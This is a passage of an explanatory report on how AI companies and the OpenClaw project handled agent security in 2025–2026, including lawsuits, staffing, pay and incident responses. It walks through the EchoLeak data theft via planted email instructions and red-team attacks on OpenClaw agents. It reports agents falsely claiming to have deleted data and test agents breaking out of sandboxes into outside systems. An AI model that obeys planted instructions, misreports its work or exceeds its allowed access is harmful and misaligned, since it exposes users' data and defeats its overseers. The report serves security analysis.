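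But the releases could have come in the same order without a race. Google may have needed longer to adapt a much larger product. It also showed its agent a month before Atlas came out, so it was not as far behind as the release dates suggest.

There is little direct evidence of why companies released browser agents before prompt injection was solved. Alphabet's shares fell 2.6 per cent on the afternoon of the Atlas launch, apparently because investors saw a threat to Google, which Alphabet owns. That helps explain why OpenAI wanted a browser, but not why it released one in October instead of waiting for better defences. Brave warned against neglecting security in "the race to build more capable AI tools", but it was a competitor and had no inside knowledge of its rivals' schedules.

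The dates do support the narrower claim that Perplexity and OpenAI released their agents knowing that attacks could succeed. Perplexity opened Comet to everyone one day after hearing about a new flaw. Both companies had taken some precautions, with Perplexity paying for a security audit and OpenAI withholding some functions. They decided the remaining risk was acceptable, and much of it fell on their users.

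### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Websites that agents visit can also object to the risk. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because Comet's agent could log in to customers' Amazon accounts and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of accessing the accounts covertly, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. It also claimed that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't look at advertising. Both companies' claims could be true, since Amazon would have a commercial reason to block even a perfectly secure agent.

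In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban in August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under the Act because Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. This was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms.

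Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" in a filing reported in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the temporary ban, so Amazon can still pursue the lawsuit.

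For now, the ruling makes it harder for a website to use the hacking law to keep out an agent it considers insecure. The ruling also rests on the idea that the user directs the agent, which fits poorly when planted text makes the agent buy something the user never asked for.

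## OpenClaw: security work in a project that grew faster than its staff

Perplexity, OpenAI and Google all had security staff when they put agents into browsers. OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that can control a user's whole computer. When it became famous in late January 2026, its only maintainer was Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had started it as an experiment on his own Mac. By the end of April, the project had received 1,309 reports of security flaws, more than half of them invalid. The volunteers who checked these reports often also reviewed fixes and released new versions.

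### From a weekend project to a foundation

OpenClaw connects a language model to the user's computer and to messaging services, so the user can send it instructions from a phone through WhatsApp or Telegram. Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. In late January he renamed it Moltbot, after Anthropic raised concerns about its trademark, and two days later he renamed it OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gained more than 60,000 stars on GitHub within four days of the second renaming. By 3 March no software project on GitHub had more stars, though a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone installed the program. The number of people contributing code grew from one to over 1,800 by late April.

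People who couldn't program could install OpenClaw, and it could then do much of what they did on their computers. Eykholt and colleagues examined the code from February 2026 and found that the agent could run commands, start programs and operate a browser. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, when installed on a personal computer, could by default reach all local files, login credentials and services. Pirch and colleagues' tests showed that its sandbox was off by default.

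Users could also add "skills" from ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone could publish them without a code review. Li and colleagues report that a security firm's first audit of ClawHub found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious, and later counts reached 1,184.

OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support. About five months after the launch, Steinberger said in *State of the Claw*, a talk known here from a partly automated summary, that banking problems were still delaying the foundation. He compared leading it to running a company without authority over the workers, because they were volunteers, and said the project needed full-time staff. By about the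 end of April, the foundation had at least one employee besides Steinberger, but most of the maintainers still had day jobs.

### One trusted person per agent

OpenClaw's protections depend on a trust model, a statement of whom the software assumes to be honest. In the September 2026 version of the *Security trust model*, the maintainers support one circle of trust for each gateway, the program that passes messages between the user's chat services and the agent. The circle can be one person or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone in it who can message the agent can use all of the agent's tools.

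In OpenClaw's security policy, the maintainers give the example of an agent shared in a workspace on Slack, an office chat service. Suppose the employee with the email agent adds it to a Slack channel that her whole company uses. The agent can still open her inbox and files, and it now takes requests from anyone in the channel. A colleague who isn't allowed to open the salary folder doesn't need to break in, because he can ask the agent to read it to him.

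Giving each colleague a separate agent on the same gateway doesn't solve the problem. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can read and search the conversations of every other agent on that gateway, including those with other people. The maintainers recommend running a separate gateway for each group, preferably on a separate machine or at least under a separate user account.

Even an agent with one trusted owner reads text from strangers. The maintainers assume that such text can manipulate the model, so they advise users to limit who can contact the agent and what it can reach. But they count a prompt injection as a vulnerability in OpenClaw only if it also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. If the employee had given her agent access to the salary file and permission to write to anyone, the maintainers would probably close a report of the theft without taking action.

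The defaults leave much of this protection to the user. In the September version, OpenClaw runs commands on its owner's computer without asking for approval, and the maintainers call this intentional. These defaults grant much more access than the documentation from 21 February recommended, which advised users to "start with the smallest access that still works" (OpenClaw, 2026).

### What 1,309 reports did to the maintainers' time

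People can report a suspected flaw to a project on GitHub by filing a security advisory, which the maintainers can publish once they have confirmed the flaw. Steinberger's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on the OpenClaw website, gives the project's count of these advisories from 10 January to 30 April 2026. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| Outcome | All reports | Marked critical | All others |
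|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 535 | 14 | 521 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 | 651 |
| Neither | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |

The maintainers rejected 87 per cent of the critical reports and 54 per cent of the rest, so the critical reports were less reliable than the others. Overall, the reports averaged about 12 a day. Steinberger had given an average of 16.6 a day in his talk, which fits his later statement that the number of new reports had dropped.

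For each report, a maintainer has to reproduce the attack and inspect the code to decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, someone has to write a fix, publish the details and release a new version. Steinberger writes that doing this five times a year was annoying but that "fifteen times a day breaks the process". He doesn't say how long a check takes, but if each took half an hour, the 746 invalid reports alone would have taken 373 hours, or more than nine working weeks for one person.

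Maintainers have to check even the reports that look doubtful, because an invalid one may name real functions in the code and read as if an expert wrote it. AI tools now let people produce such reports faster than anyone can check them, and Steinberger doesn't trust software to settle every case. Few reports came with a usable fix, and a rushed fix could break the product.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many worthless security reports that in January they stopped paying rewards for valid ones. OpenClaw offered no rewards, and an earlier version of its security policy called the project "a labor of love" with no budget for paid reports. Steinberger thinks people report flaws in OpenClaw anyway because a published one helps their careers. Someone who files a report gets the credit if it is valid and loses little if it isn't, but the maintainers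 have to do the work of checking it either way.

Written rules about what counts as a flaw helped the maintainers close bad reports faster, but they also make the figures harder to interpret. Some of the 746 reports described attacks that don't work. Others described things OpenClaw is supposed to do, such as running commands, and some of those can be dangerous even though they fall outside the trust model. Steinberger doesn't separate the two groups, so the count doesn't show that 57 per cent of the reported dangers were imaginary. The 535 published reports are also a lot of confirmed problems for a small group to handle in under four months.

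The project's own filters created similar work. In one month the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills an automated scanner had wrongly flagged as suspicious.

### What changed, and who paid for it

The maintainers repaired flaws in login checks, approvals and sandboxing, and tightened the lists of what OpenClaw permits. They released repairs quickly, accepting that some updates would cause trouble or break things that used to work. They also moved functions out of the core program into optional plugins, which leaves less code for an attacker to target and fewer outside packages to tamper with. Steinberger used to publish every release alone. A second person from the foundation now works on releases with him, and each release requires a sign-off.

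Steinberger says the security work took features away from ordinary users, including some that had been safe for a person running the agent on a single machine at home. Most of the new protections address threats that arise when several people use one system, which most users never face. He prioritized these threats because companies had begun to run OpenClaw in their daily operations. Home users still benefit from the smaller core and from a change that keeps passwords out of prompts and logs.

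Companies also supplied much of the help, according to Steinberger's list.

| Company | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Engineers' time, and work on the protective software NemoClaw and OpenShell |
| Tencent | Full-time maintainers, and a direct line to its own security team |
| OpenAI | Use of its models, and a tool that searches code for flaws |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Support through GitHub's fund for securing open-source software |
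| Atlassian and other business partners | Input on deployment, audit records, identity checks and passwords |
| Convex | Help with maintaining ClawHub |
| Blacksmith | Computing capacity for tests |

The list doesn't include money, engineer numbers or hours, so it can't show how much of the work each company paid for. Several of the companies had their own reasons to help. Nvidia's NemoClaw is built on OpenClaw, and OpenAI employs Steinberger, who leads a team there called Claw Labs. In his talk, he said he had recruited maintainers from several companies partly so OpenAI would not appear to control the project.

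### The "Agents of Chaos" study

In February 2026, while the maintainers were dealing with the early reports, Shapira and colleagues invited 20 AI researchers to try to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the researchers' real ones. It had an email account, memory that lasted between conversations and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira's team wanted to find out which failures were possible and did not try to measure how often they occur.

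The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches, many of which began with a request from someone who didn't own the agent. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and obtained a list of 124 emails from one agent, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with a bank account number.

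One researcher changed a Discord account's display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused to obey. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name, and the researcher got it to delete the files that held its memory and instructions.

In another attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the shared document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and added holidays on which special rules applied. When reminded of one holiday, the agent tried to talk other agents into shutting down.

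The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* led with a different failure. A researcher told an agent a made-up password, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, so with the researcher's approval it reset its mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner found the email still in the online mailbox.

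The agents also resisted several attacks. One agent refused to spread hidden instructions to other agents, whether they arrived in coded text or an image, and it ignored more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. Another wouldn't forge the sender's address on an email, even after a researcher insisted it was a harmless exercise.

### Whether the study tested OpenClaw as people use it

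Steinberger objects that the researchers ran OpenClaw "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails", without a sandbox, and presented the results as what users get by default. Sudo lets a program run with administrator rights on a computer.

The researchers had disclosed most of this. In the first version of the paper, from 23 February, they wrote that the agents could run any command, that some had sudo and that nothing restricted their tools. They described these as their own choices, but their description of the setup didn't mention that OpenClaw's maintainers advised against letting untrusted people message an agent. In a later version, Shapira and colleagues added that the settings differed from the defaults and that they had not followed this advice. They now call their setup "homebrewed".

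Steinberger's objection is strongest on sharing a gateway. Many of the attackers were people the trust model excludes, and by 21 February, while the study was still running, the documentation recommended against sharing a gateway among people who don't trust each other. The researchers had also told the agents to help any researcher who asked, according to the study's website (Shapira, 2026). This makes it less surprising that the agents obeyed people other than their owners.

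His other complaints are harder to assess. The virtual machines did act as a kind of sandbox by keeping the agents away from the researchers' own files, but they didn't limit what an agent could do on its own machine or with the emails it handled. OpenClaw's defaults in September let the agent run commands without approval. If the defaults in February were similar, the agents in the study were closer to an ordinary installation than Steinberger suggests. The September documentation doesn't settle whether they were, and the researchers themselves now describe the unrestricted access as a departure from the defaults.

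Some of the findings also apply to people who never share an agent. An owner who asks an agent to delete an email could receive the same false report that it is gone. Anyone who knows the address of an agent that answers email can send it messages, and one researcher disabled an agent's mail server by sending about ten with large attachments.

### Whether growth came before security

Li and colleagues argue that OpenClaw developed faster than its maintainers could organise its security. When outsiders began contributing in January, the project had no security response team. Li and colleagues also trace its most serious vulnerabilities to the features that made it easy to adopt, including control by chat message, access to the whole computer and an open marketplace. They cite nine new entries in a vulnerability tracker over four days in March. These fit their argument, but Steinberger points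 out that a project also collects more entries when more people examine it.

Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that better maintenance could remove the main risk. He told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that the more access such agents have, the more interesting they become, "but also the more dangerous". The developers can fix individual flaws, but the autonomy that makes people want OpenClaw also makes it hard to control. Shea-Blymyer still saw an advantage in hobbyists trying it first, since companies could learn from their mistakes.

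The order of events supports the critics. Tens of thousands of people had starred OpenClaw before it had a second person working on releases or a foundation to employ one. It is less clear that Steinberger chose growth over security in January, because he had little control over how fast his experiment became popular. The default settings are better evidence of his priorities, since the maintainers have had months to change them but defend them as a convenience.

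By 17 May, the date of codepipelines' *OpenClaw outlines its security roadmap* (2026), the project had published a longer security plan, *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*. The plan describes some work as finished and some as still research. One finished part is fs-safe, a set of shared functions that stop a plugin from accidentally writing outside its own folder. It isn't a sandbox, so a plugin with permission to run any command can still change other files.

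Another part, Proxyline, deals with attacks in which someone makes a web address lead to a harmless server when OpenClaw checks it and to a private one a moment later, when OpenClaw connects. Proxyline sends the traffic through a proxy that can check the destination at the moment of connection. Other programs that the agent starts may bypass the proxy.

The maintainers also want fewer and better permission prompts, because users tire of approving them and turn them off. OpenClaw now checks for forbidden commands hidden inside permitted ones, since hiding them this way had also worked against the GitHub assistant. The maintainers plan to attach safety evidence to each version of a plugin on the ClawHub marketplace. OpenClaw refuses to install versions that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined.

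The plan includes 148 rules for detecting old mistakes in proposed code, and this is the part most likely to save the maintainers time. Each rule comes from an earlier advisory, report or code review. If a contributor reintroduces a repaired flaw, the software can catch it before anyone has to file another report. The maintainers accept only precise rules, because they expect to start ignoring any that raise too many false alarms.

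## Microsoft: security written into priorities and pay

Unlike OpenClaw's volunteers, who had no budget for security reports, Microsoft has had money and specialists for decades. Its leaders have twice told employees in writing to put security ahead of new features. The second time, in 2024, the company also made security part of every employee's performance review and of its top executives' bonuses.

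### Two memos, 22 years apart

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, wrote the first memo in January 2002, after computer worms spread through flaws in the company's software. He called the new priority Trustworthy Computing and told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Microsoft then took about 8,500 Windows engineers off new development for roughly ten weeks to train in security and search existing code for flaws. In 2014 the company closed its separate Trustworthy Computing group during a round of layoffs and moved the remaining staff to other divisions.

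In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of about 500 people, including senior American officials. That November Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme of security repairs. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major attacks, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft had given security too little priority, according to VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* quotes the panel's view that the company's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". The panel also thought Microsoft had drifted from Gates's principle and advised the company to consider delaying new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

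A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the panel's findings in a memo to all employees, *Prioritizing security above all else*. CRN's *Nadella To Microsoft* quotes his rule for anyone who had to choose between security and another priority: "Do security." He added that this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features or support for older systems.

To carry this out, Microsoft then appointed deputy security chiefs, who are jointly responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. This could reduce the unclear ownership that IBM's developers described. Microsoft's head of human resources, Kathleen Hogan, told staff that everyone would have security as a "Core Priority". Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* reports that the company added this priority to its performance review tool.

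An early test of the rule was Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen so the user can search them later. Microsoft announced it less than three weeks after Nadella's memo and planned to switch it on by default. Outside security researchers soon showed that other programs could easily read what an early version had stored. Only after that did Microsoft make the feature optional, redesign its protections and delay the general release until April 2025.

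### How much of the chief executive's pay depends on security

In the proxy statement it sent to shareholders in 2025, Microsoft explained how it had calculated Nadella's cash bonus for the financial year that ended that June. His salary was $2.5 million and his target bonus was 300 per cent of it, or $7.5 million. The company multiplied the target by a weighted average of four scores:

$$\text{bonus} = \$7.5\text{m} \times (0.7F + 0.1S + 0.1P + 0.1C)$$

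Here $F$ is the score for financial results, $S$ for security, $P$ for products, customers and other stakeholders, and $C$ for culture. A score of 100 per cent means he met the target, and $S$, $P$ and $C$ can each reach 200 per cent. The independent members of Microsoft's board gave him 140 per cent for security, 160 for products and 155 for culture, and the financial score was 117. The weighted average was 127.4 per cent, so he received $9.555 million.

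Security accounted for $1.05 million of that bonus. This was about 1.1 per cent of Nadella's total pay for the year, which was $96.4 million according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). The difference between the lowest and highest possible security scores was worth $1.5 million, less than 2 per cent of his pay.

Most of Nadella's pay comes from stock, and the size of those awards doesn't depend directly on security. In the same financial year, Microsoft used four measures of revenue growth to help determine how many shares its executives would earn, a number it later adjusts for shareholder returns. One measure, revenue from Xbox content and services, had a weight of 15 per cent. If Microsoft used that weight throughout the three years of Nadella's $50 million target award, Xbox revenue would determine $7.5 million of it, ten times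 the $750,000 that his target bonus assigned to security. A serious breach could still reduce his stock awards by driving away customers or lowering the share price. But that incentive existed before 2024, and it didn't prevent the failures that the Review Board criticised.

The year before the formula took effect, Nadella asked the board to reduce his 2024 bonus because of the security failures, and the board lowered it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million, VietnamPlus reports. The reduction was more than five times what the security score contributed a year later. His total pay still rose by about 63 per cent, to $79.1 million, mainly because his stock awards were worth more.

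Security may weigh slightly more for top executives other than Nadella. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine one-third of the part of each leader's bonus that depends on individual performance. That part is half of these executives' bonuses, so security would account for about 17 per cent of the total bonus. For the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, this comes to roughly $417,000, or 1.8 per cent of her target pay of about $23 million.

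### What "34,000 engineers" means

Microsoft has published an unusually large figure for its security effort, but has worded it in several ways.

| Date | Microsoft's description of the effort |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers since the initiative began |
| April 2025 | The equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months |
| November 2025 | The equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full-time on security |

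The first wording is from BusinessWorld's *A commitment to a safer future for the Philippines*, and the other two are from the April and November editions of Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). "Equivalent" means the company adds up working time, so two engineers who each spend half their time on security count as one. The figure therefore doesn't show the size of a security department or the number of new employees.

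The meaning of the April 2025 figure also depends on the period it covers. If it covered all 17 months since the initiative began, the average was about 22,000 full-time engineers. If Microsoft was repeating its September figure, which covered roughly the first 11 months, it gave no new information about the months since then.

Taken at face value, 35,000 engineers would be about 15 per cent of the 228,000 people Microsoft employed in mid-2025. The work included strengthening login systems, isolating the computers that run its services, and detecting attacks across the company. Microsoft doesn't say how much of the work went to AI agents. Much of it was long-term repair of existing systems, unlike the emergency transfers of engineers that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

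### Which rules remain in 2026

| Rule from 2024 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Choose security over other priorities | Microsoft still used the slogan "Security above all else" in July 2026 |
| Include security in every employee's review | In July 2026 Microsoft called security a "core responsibility" of every employee and said it was strengthening performance expectations |
| Link executives' bonuses to security | Confirmed for the year to June 2025; the weight for the following year is unclear |
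| Make senior security staff accountable | The deputy security chiefs remained in place in July 2026, along with a central register of risks |

The July evidence comes from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). The slogan and the phrase "core responsibility" don't show how often managers delay a feature for security or mark down an employee for neglecting it. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lists security, quality and AI innovation as priorities and calls the first two "non-negotiable".

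Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026. His bonus was $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. Constantin attributes part of the pressure on Nadella's bonus to lower Xbox revenue and doesn't mention security. If the 2025 formula still applied, a perfect security score would have accounted for only $1.5 million, or 1.7 per cent of his total pay.

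Microsoft's staffing and pay decisions in late 2026 give mixed evidence of how much it prioritizes security. It offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees, including people working on its AI assistant Copilot and on Windows, but exempted security staff, Rediff reports. It also exempted marketing staff, so protecting security work may not have been the reason. Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, promised larger stock awards to its best performers. The head of Azure justified the change by citing intense competition in AI, according to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*. If managers mainly reward new AI features, those awards could outweigh the security priority in an engineer's review, but the published extracts from his memo don't explain how managers will judge performance.

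### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a user's email and company files to answer questions. In January 2025, eight months after Nadella's memo, researchers at Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal this information by sending one email.

The recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If she later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the stranger's email along with her private files. Instructions planted in the email then made Copilot put private information into the web address of an image in its answer. When the program tried to display the image, it sent the address containing that information to the attacker.

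Microsoft had several protections against this. A detector looked for planted instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as ordinary advice to the email's recipient. A filter removed outside links but missed some ways of writing them. The program also loaded images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found approved Microsoft services that would pass the request on. This last protection was a security boundary, and it failed because it allowed a route an attacker could use, much as some of Anthropic's containment had.

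Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. It rated the flaw critical and said it had found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. The fix took about five months, which Aim's chief technology officer considered slow.

EchoLeak shows that the 2024 rule had not made Copilot secure by January 2025. Engineers may still have followed the rule, since Microsoft released Copilot to businesses in November 2023 and the weakness may have been older than the memo.

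In July 2025, Microsoft's security response team explained how the company defends such products. It uses detectors and marks untrusted text, but accepts that these measures will miss some attacks, so it also blocks known routes for sending data out and asks users to approve certain actions. Microsoft's researchers have also developed FIDES, a design that labels data much as CaMeL does.

### How Windows isolates agents

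In November 2025, Microsoft released a preview of agents that can work with files and programs on a Windows computer. These features were off until an administrator switched them on. OpenAI made the opposite, less strict choice with Lockdown Mode.

Each Windows agent has an account separate from the user's and works in its own desktop session. Windows can therefore give the agent different permissions and record whether the user or the agent made a change. If the agent tries to open a protected folder that only the user's account may read, Windows blocks it.

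The first preview still gave agents access to several folders where people keep most of their files, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. If the employee kept the salary file in Documents, the separate account wouldn't protect it. Microsoft soon changed the design so that an agent has to ask before using these folders. This narrows the agent's access but adds another permission prompt.

Microsoft warned users that text planted in a document or on the screen could still make an agent steal data or install harmful software. It advised them to turn the features on only if they understood the risks. Like OpenAI's warnings about Atlas, this advice leaves a difficult judgement to the user, although people who never turn the features on aren't exposed.

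The off switch and the separate accounts are consistent with Nadella's rule. They may also reflect the criticism of Recall, or ordinary caution about an unfinished product. The July 2026 progress report mentions another control, which gives each company agent a managed identity so that administrators can limit and later withdraw its access.

### Effort and results

Much of the security data Microsoft publishes tracks effort or the spread of protections rather than results. By July 2026, more than 99 per cent of full-time employees had completed mandatory training, and the company had removed 1.4 million unused applications. It also reported that 99.97 per cent of its combinations of users and devices had login methods that resist phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into giving away access. This is closer to a result because it closes a common route of attack. But it wouldn't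 have stopped the hackers in 2023, who forged their logins with a stolen key.

By Microsoft's assessment, much of the programme remains unfinished. The company said in July that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) counted 28 objectives the year before. If that total hasn't changed, the other ten are in none of these groups.

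The board also emphasised effort when it explained Nadella's security score, citing the 34,000 engineers, a new security programme for European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. It credited him with "quantifiable progress" too, but its published explanation gave no figures for this and didn't mention EchoLeak, which researchers reported and Microsoft fixed during the same financial year.

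An outside review can test such claims because investigators may obtain records that the company wouldn't publish. The Review Board conducted such a review of the 2023 attack, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, so the board never checked whether its advice had worked.

Flaw counts are harder to interpret, because two Microsoft policies can raise the number of known flaws without making its products any less secure. In June 2024 the company began publishing entries for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak received such an entry, whereas a similar flaw a few years earlier might have remained private. Microsoft also reported in November 2025 that it had paid $17 million to encourage people to disclose flaws responsibly.

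Incidents show actual harm, but serious ones are rare and depend partly on what attackers choose to target. In July 2025, hackers got around an incomplete earlier fix to SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and broke into hundreds of organisations that ran it on their own servers. The attack is evidence that the initiative had not yet solved Microsoft's security problems, but nobody can tell from one attack whether there would have been more without the initiative.

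Even a clear fall in incidents wouldn't show that the pay rule had caused it. Microsoft introduced the rule within months of the Review Board's report, Nadella's memo and the new staff reviews, while government customers were demanding improvements. Any of these could have changed what engineers did, and there is no way to observe what they would have done under the same criticism if bonuses had stayed the same.

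## OpenAI and Anthropic: staff and computing moved to security in 2026

Microsoft's security programme has run for years, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each moved engineers to security work within weeks in 2026 and halted some of their training and testing. Agents that the two companies were evaluating had broken into other organisations' systems, although Anthropic had moved most of those engineers before the break-ins. Both companies have published some figures, but not the totals needed to calculate what share of their staff or computing power went to security.

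### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team was to research alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

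The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2023. If capacity later grew tenfold, that amount would be 2 per cent of the new total. The research also aimed to change how models behave, so even with all the promised computing, the team might have built few security boundaries.

### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

Some employees were already complaining about OpenAI's security before it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter described the complaints to Reuters, whose investigation The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Staff had taken their concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

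Most of the complaints were about theft. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023, researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in a memo that China could infiltrate the company, which he showed to some board members after a hacker took details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only chat channels open to all staff, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

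Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and OpenAI didn't always check the changes for security problems. The company replied that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024.

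OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict the claim about its past practice, and Reuters doesn't report when the regular reviews began. The three people worried that outsiders could attack the sandboxes, so their account doesn't establish that missing reviews let OpenAI's own agents escape. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition for the industry's weak security, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

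### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) published a statement about this on 21 July. OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to establish what the agents had done, and with two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess their behaviour. The intrusion has led to legal claims and questions from the White House.

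OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, which the company reported on 30 July. An outside evaluator's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of it. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

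### How many engineers moved

In early April, more than three months before these disclosures, Anthropic had begun its largest transfer of staff. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and Anthropic's own use of autonomous agents had outgrown its methods for controlling access.

Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on security and safeguards against misuse, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other changes, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model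 behaves, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

The effort did not address the weakness that the July incidents exposed. Anthropic says it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside parties, for which it had usually checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Moving many engineers to security can therefore still leave a serious gap if nobody assigns them to the right systems.

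At OpenAI, the transfer came after the Hugging Face intrusion. One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. Volný's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026), a Czech report on OpenAI's later security plans, gives the same fraction but calls them product engineers. The terms can mean different groups, since production engineers usually keep live systems running while product engineers build features. According to Volný, the reassigned engineers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to investigate suspected flaws, reproduce them in an isolated environment and prepare repairs.

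OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how this kind of work grew into a permanent system called the Defense Factory. Software investigates each suspected flaw, merges duplicate reports and identifies who is responsible for the affected code. Engineers then receive a tested repair, and the software checks again after they install it. Assigning an owner to every flaw addresses the unclear ownership that IBM's developers described.

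The two staffing figures are hard to compare because each lacks a different piece of information.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reported transfer | A quarter of production or product engineers | About 150 product engineers |
| Who reported it | One unnamed source and press reports | The company |
| Start | August 2026 | Early April 2026 |
| Duration | Unknown | Until early summer for most teams |
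| Missing total | How many such engineers OpenAI had | How many product engineers Anthropic had |

A quarter could mean 50 engineers out of 200 or 500 out of 2,000. Anthropic's total headcount was about 5,300 at the end of September, according to the company's stock-market filing, as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator thezvi. The 150 engineers would be just under 3 per cent of that. Their share was probably higher in April, because Anthropic has been growing quickly, and they were certainly a larger share of product engineers. If all 150 had stayed for ten weeks, they would have done about 29 engineer-years of work, some of it on reliability and privacy.

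Job postings can't fill these gaps, even in a study of about 1,080 of them. A posting shows that a company wants to hire someone, but not whether anyone took the job or what existing staff are doing, so a count of postings would miss both companies' transfers. Companies also describe similar work differently. One may advertise for a security engineer while another expects every infrastructure engineer to build sandboxes.

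### What stopped and what started again

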